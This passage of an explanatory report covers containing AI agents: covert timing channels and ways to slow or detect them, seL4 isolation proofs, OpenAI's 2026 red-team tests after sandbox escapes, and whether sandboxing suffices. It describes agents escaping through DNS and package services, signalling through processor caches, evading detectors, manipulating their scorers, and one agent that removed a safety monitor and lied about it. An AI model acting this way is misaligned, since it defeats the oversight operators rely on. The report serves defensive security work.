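Random delay works better on a link between two machines, where the operator controls every message. In the earlier example of a public program that adds records to a secret database, the leak came from the timing of the database's confirmations. A data diode, which physically allows traffic in only one direction, closes this channel, but then the sender can't tell whether a record was lost.

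In 1993, Kang and Moskowitz proposed a compromise called the pump. The public program sends each record to the pump, which stores it and passes it on to the database. The pump itself sends the confirmation, after a random delay whose average follows the database's recent response times. When the database is busy, the longer delays slow the public program down, which keeps the pump's storage from overflowing. The program can't measure the time of an individual response.

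Suppose the pump averages the last 50 response times, which are usually about 100 milliseconds. If a program on the secret side delays one response by 50 milliseconds, the average rises by only 1 millisecond, and the random delay hides the difference. To send a readable signal, the program would have to slow down most of the 50 responses, which takes at least five seconds. At one bit every five seconds, sending a 256-bit key would take about 21 minutes.

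The pump limits this one link. If the two programs also share a processor, they can still use its cache.

### Detecting a channel in use

An operator can also leave a channel open and watch for its use. Processors have counters that record events such as failed cache lookups. A cache channel tends to produce these failures in a regular rhythm, as the sender and receiver push each other's data out of the cache. On a network link, the equivalent sign is an unusual pattern in the gaps between messages. The operator can also read the code an AI agent writes. A script that fills memory and times thousands of reads would be suspicious if the agent's task were to speed up a sales report.

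Detecting a covert channel is easier for researchers in a laboratory than for an operator. Ge and colleagues chose what the sender sent, so they could test whether the receiver's measurements depended on it, although their 95% threshold would wrongly flag about one leak-free channel in twenty. An operator doesn't know what a hidden message contains and can only look for suspicious patterns, which ordinary programs may also produce.

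Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work at scale. Suppose a detector watches the 3.1 million sandboxes that Amazon's training service created in two weeks. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the sandboxes that don't use a covert channel and misses 10% of those that do. If ten sandboxes used one, the detector would catch nine and raise about 3,100 false alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take six or seven people working full-time. A sender who knows about the detector could also transmit more slowly or irregularly to avoid it.

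Detection also needs to be fast. A detector that needs one minute of data will detect the theft of a key only after the key has been stolen. The operator can still limit the damage by revoking the key, but has no equivalent remedy if the stolen data is a customer's medical history.

### Matching the remedy to the secret

| Remedy | Channels affected | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate servers | Everything inside a server | 25% more servers when ten large projects are separated, about 31 times as many for single sandboxes | Network, power supply, shared services |
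| Whole GPU for each tenant | GPU caches, memory and counters | Up to six sevenths of the GPU idle | Traces left for the next tenant unless the operator clears them; the rest of the server if tenants share it |
| Separate cores | Caches and predictors inside a core | Some unused core capacity | Last-level cache, memory bus |
| Cache colouring | Last-level cache and sometimes the second level | Less cache for each program | Memory bus, traces inside a core |
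| Clearing the core and waiting a fixed time | Programs that take turns on a core | About 0.3–2% at each design's tested switching rate | Parts that the hardware can't clear, memory bus |
| Coarse clocks and noise | Most timing channels | Less accurate timing, slower programs | A slower channel |
| Pump | Confirmations on a one-way link | Storage and some delay | A very slow channel on that link, all channels elsewhere |
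| Detection | Known patterns of use | Staff time for false alarms | Short messages, disguised signals |

Slowing a covert channel does little to protect a credential. At 290 bits per second, a channel could leak the company's cloud token in about a second, and even the remaining leak through the second-level cache could transmit it in ten seconds. The company should either stop sharing the hardware or use a credential broker to keep the token outside the sandbox. The broker is much cheaper. If the agent must hold a token, a short lifetime ensures that the token expires before the slowest channels can leak it.

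A covert channel that carries 290 bits per second could leak a 200-character customer record, or 1,600 bits, in about six seconds. A broker can't keep the record from the agent if the agent has to read it to do its work. The company could run the few tasks that need real customer data on separate servers and let the other tasks share servers. It could also give each task only the records it needs, since a full 15-kilobyte customer list would take seven minutes to leak at that rate.

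Model weights are so large that almost any of these remedies is enough to protect them from covert channels. At 290 bits per second, a terabyte would take nearly 900 years to leak, leaving plenty of time to detect the transfer. A company that mainly wants to protect its weights should spend its money on network limits first, because an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry a terabyte in a little over two hours.

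## Testing and proving isolation

An operator can gather evidence that a sandbox works from mathematical proofs and from tests. A proof covers every possible input, but it applies to a description of the system, so it is only as reliable as that description. Tests use the real system or a copy, but cover only the attacks that somebody tries. The best-known proofs of isolation concern seL4, the small kernel on which researchers built time protection. The testing evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, which had teams of its own agents attack its training environment in autumn 2026.

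### What the seL4 proofs establish

In 2009, Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, proved that the code of the seL4 kernel follows its specification, a precise description in logic of what each system call may do. They first proved that a detailed design of the kernel never does anything the specification forbids, then that the C code never does anything the design forbids. A program called Isabelle checked every step of the proof.

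This property, called functional correctness, rules out many of the flaws that attackers use against ordinary kernels. For example, a program might send a kernel more data than fits in the space reserved for it, so that the excess overwrites other kernel memory. The seL4 specification defines the kernel's response to every possible call, and none of those responses includes such overwriting.

A kernel could still follow a bad specification correctly, so the team added two security proofs. The 2011 integrity proof shows that a program can change only the data its access rights allow. The 2013 confidentiality proof shows that a program can't learn about data it has no right to read. This property is a form of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, and it covers storage channels in the kernel as well as direct reads. If the coding agent and the neighbour's job ran in separate partitions on seL4,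 the agent couldn't signal to the neighbour by making a kernel call fail.

The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the first proof was about 200,000 lines long. The project took around 20 person-years. About 11 went into the proof and most of the rest into tools that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about 2.2 person-years. Early use of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects before the main verification began, and verification uncovered another 144.

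### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes and that memory returns what a program stored there. Hardware flaws such as Meltdown and Rowhammer break these assumptions even when the kernel's code has no errors. The 2009 proof also assumed that the assembly code, the startup code and the compiler were correct. For some processors, researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the compiled machine code against the C code.

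A network card or GPU can write to memory without going through the kernel, so the operator must either forbid this or restrict it with an IOMMU. The confidentiality proof further requires that partitions take turns on a fixed schedule and receive no interrupts from devices, since an interrupt could reveal one partition's activity to another. The main proofs are also for a kernel that runs on a single core, while a server for AI work has dozens.

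The proofs also don't cover the operator's configuration. If somebody gives the agent's partition the right to read the customer database, seL4 will let the agent read it, as its specification requires.

The 2013 proof left out time, so it didn't cover the cache channels that researchers have measured between virtual machines. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* described time protection in a mathematical form that can be linked to the confidentiality proof. But in September 2026 the seL4 researchers were still adding the fixed wait to their newest design, so they had no finished system that a complete timing proof could cover.

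### Why a proof does not cover an AI cluster

seL4 can act as a hypervisor, so a company could in principle run its coding agent in a virtual machine on top of it. The agent would also need a network, storage and perhaps a GPU, each with its own driver.

The first seL4 proof had about 23 lines for each line of C. If the GPU driver has a million lines of code, a proof at that ratio would need 23 million lines and, at the same rate of work, take more than 1,200 person-years. Researchers would also need an exact description of the GPU and its internal software, which manufacturers don't normally publish, and they would have to update the proof whenever the driver changed.

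A company can avoid some of this work by running the driver in a separate partition and using an IOMMU to limit which memory the GPU can access. A flaw in the driver then shouldn't affect partitions that don't use the GPU. Tenants who share the GPU would still depend on the driver and the chip to keep their data apart.

Much of a cluster's isolation also depends on services outside any one machine. In July, OpenAI's network rules allowed agents to contact the package service that gave them a route to the internet. A verified kernel would still have delivered those requests, because the rules allowed them. Proofs are more practical for small components with a narrow job, such as a machine that only filters network traffic or holds signing keys.

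### OpenAI's red-team programme

A red team attacks a system at its owner's request to find weaknesses. After a model escaped through a DNS resolver on 20 September, OpenAI formed red teams, gave them its source code and had them attack isolated copies of its research infrastructure. The teams used hundreds of billions of tokens, and they included the agents that built the cache channel between microVMs.

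The teams aimed to communicate between sandboxes, reach the live internet and cross an internal security boundary. According to Tom's Hardware, further tests assumed that the inner protections had already failed. In these tests, an agent started outside its sandbox, beyond the monitors' reach and with full control of the host, and tried to get to the internet.

The company could safely try destructive attacks because it used copies. But a copy may lack mistakes that exist only in the live system, such as a firewall rule somebody changed by hand, and several of the year's incidents began with a misconfiguration.

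The agents made progress towards all three goals.

| Goal | What the agents found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Cross a security boundary | Unknown flaws in open-source software, including ways out of virtual machines | Patched the software and informed its maintainers |
| Reach the internet | Flaws in services that still had outside connections | Patched software and tightened network rules |
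| Communicate between sandboxes | Covert channels, including one through the processor's cache | Added checks to its monitoring |

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as reporting that agents found flaws in "almost every one" of the services that still had outside connections, which gave the agents limited internet access. OpenAI had by then spent about two months strengthening its environment.

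One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. An attacker could run code on a system by sending it malicious data. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They hadn't released a new version, so users kept running the faulty one until OpenAI reported the flaw.

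OpenAI also fixed the DNS weakness that had led to the pause. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the company added blocks in two independent layers and now allows lookups only for approved domains and record types. OpenAI won't resume training the model involved.

### The decision to resume training

OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. It explained the decision in a 23 October statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It said the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding it from the company's monitors.

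That is a narrower claim than saying there was no route, because it allows for routes that take a lot of skill and routes that the monitors would notice. The decision to resume therefore depended partly on how well the monitors work and how quickly OpenAI can stop a run.

The September incident gave mixed evidence on both. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began checking it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand after about two and a half hours.

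OpenAI has since built a central control system, Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the inference servers, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop producing output. The faster stop matters a great deal for large files, because a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry about 1.1 terabytes in two and a half hours but only 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds. However, 35 seconds is still long enough to send out a password, and a script that the agent had already started could keep running unless OpenAI also stopped the sandbox.

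The monitors have also had flaws. During a trial review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Indian Express. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing The Verge, describes a separate case in which a GPT-6 Astra agent doing internal coding work removed a safety monitor and then lied about it.

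### What an unsuccessful search shows

OpenAI chose the tests, ran them, judged the results and decided when to resume a business activity in which it had a strong interest. The company published embarrassing findings, and other software developers could confirm flaws such as the one in Brotli. But outsiders can't easily check its claim about the routes the agents failed to find.

Even an honest tester can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping in each run, and the tester makes 300 independent attempts. The chance that all 300 fail is

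0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97.

So the tester would probably find nothing. If a company ran 3.1 million sandboxes, as Amazon's training service did in two weeks, it should expect about 310 escapes. Real escapes aren't independent, because an agent that discovers a method can use it repeatedly or pass it on.

Red-team results also go out of date. A new model may find flaws that the testing agents missed, and a routine software update may introduce others. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous tests. In an announcement quoted by ETV Bharat, it also made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

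A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that it's hard to make them as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity. For isolation, a safety case could at least state which boundaries the company tested, what information the agents had and which flaws remain unfixed, so that an outside reviewer could challenge the argument.

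### When several layers fail together

Companies use several layers of isolation so that one flaw isn't enough for an escape. In November 2026, OpenAI listed three for its research environment: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the host, and network limits that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

Suppose each layer fails in one run out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is

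0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. In general, for layers A, B and C, the chance is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed).

Independence means that the second and third factors are still 0.01 after the earlier layers have failed.

Now suppose that a single administrator account can change all three layers, and that an agent gets hold of the account in one run out of a thousand. The total risk becomes

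0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001.

This is about a thousand times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the account, so adding a fourth layer under the same account would make almost no difference.

Layers that share no software or accounts can still fail together, because an attacker skilled enough to break one may be able to break the others. Suppose one agent in a hundred can break all three layers and the rest can't break any. In separate tests, each layer would fail one time in a hundred, and all three would fail together just as often.

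| Situation | Chance that all three layers fail | Expected failures in 3.1 million sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 |
| Shared administrator account | About 1 in 1,000 | 3,100 |
| The same agents can break every layer | 1 in 100 | 31,000 |

The figures are invented, but OpenAI's systems did have links of this kind in July. Its package service connected runs that were supposed to be separate and gave them a route to the internet. On 19 July, agents with administrator access to a cluster read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so the same access threatened both the isolation and the company's ability to detect its failure. One of the lessons OpenAI later listed was that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

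OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a related design goal, that compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. To meet it, the company began removing shared services and reducing permanent access rights. Other operators can work toward the same goal by giving each layer its own administrator account and running each layer's controls on a separate machine. Using different software for each layer also helps, since two firewalls of the same make may have the same flaw.

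The tests in which an agent already controlled the host are especially useful here because they estimate how often the outer layer fails once the inner ones have failed, which is the rate required for the calculation. In one of these tests, the agent found a way to make an outside request through a permitted service. Testing each layer only against an attacker still inside the sandbox would have missed this.

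### Is sandboxing enough?

Some researchers think companies can't solve the problem with better isolation. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack, calls it a "losing battle" to focus solely on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months. If they have the same motives as the agents in July, they will search just as hard for gaps.

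Cotra was struck that the agents kept cooperating after they had found the answers to their tasks, and that they tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them. A stronger sandbox wouldn't remove their motive to do this. She wants research into training models that don't try to cheat, and minimum standards that apply to every company.

Her team's evidence has its own limits. To get through more than 70,000 messages and files in six days, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe it deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

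Others see the incidents of 2026 as failures to apply known security methods. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of Sophos said that a test like OpenAI's belongs in an air-gapped environment. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the company's evaluations "maybe a little sloppy". Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* notes that the test machines in Anthropic's incidents had live internet access, and that the only barrier was a sentence in the prompt. OpenAI said its own incident at the testing company Irregular involved neither a sandbox escape nor an unknown flaw.

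The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) assesses other people's arguments on the question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* He criticizes OpenAI's response to the July incident. Besides the missed warning in May, he points out that when staff rebuilt the package server in July, they didn't patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. These were ordinary security mistakes, so July is a poor test of what careful isolation could achieve.

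OpenAI's red-team tests are better evidence, because by then the company had moved its workloads into virtual machines and removed the package service. The agents still found ways out, which supports Cotra's view that capable agents will keep finding flaws in complicated systems. However, the agents had the source code and the environment still had outside connections, so the tests don't show that an air gap would fail. They do show that a company can use its models to find flaws before other agents do. Whether this advantage lasts depends on how quickly the company can fix those flaws, and the Brotli fix sat unreleased for months.

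OpenAI combines isolation with monitoring, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and training the model to behave as intended. It now rejects relying on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. During training, the company still depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet rely on the model's behaviour to prevent harm.

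日本時事新聞 reports that once OpenAI's employees start using a model for their work, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company requires tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily monitors can follow it.

The case for trying stricter isolation first is strongest for dangerous evaluations, such as those that ask a model to attack computer systems, because a company can run them on separate machines with no outside connection and accept the inconvenience. It can't isolate a coding assistant this way if users expect the assistant to read their messages, change their code and install software from the internet.
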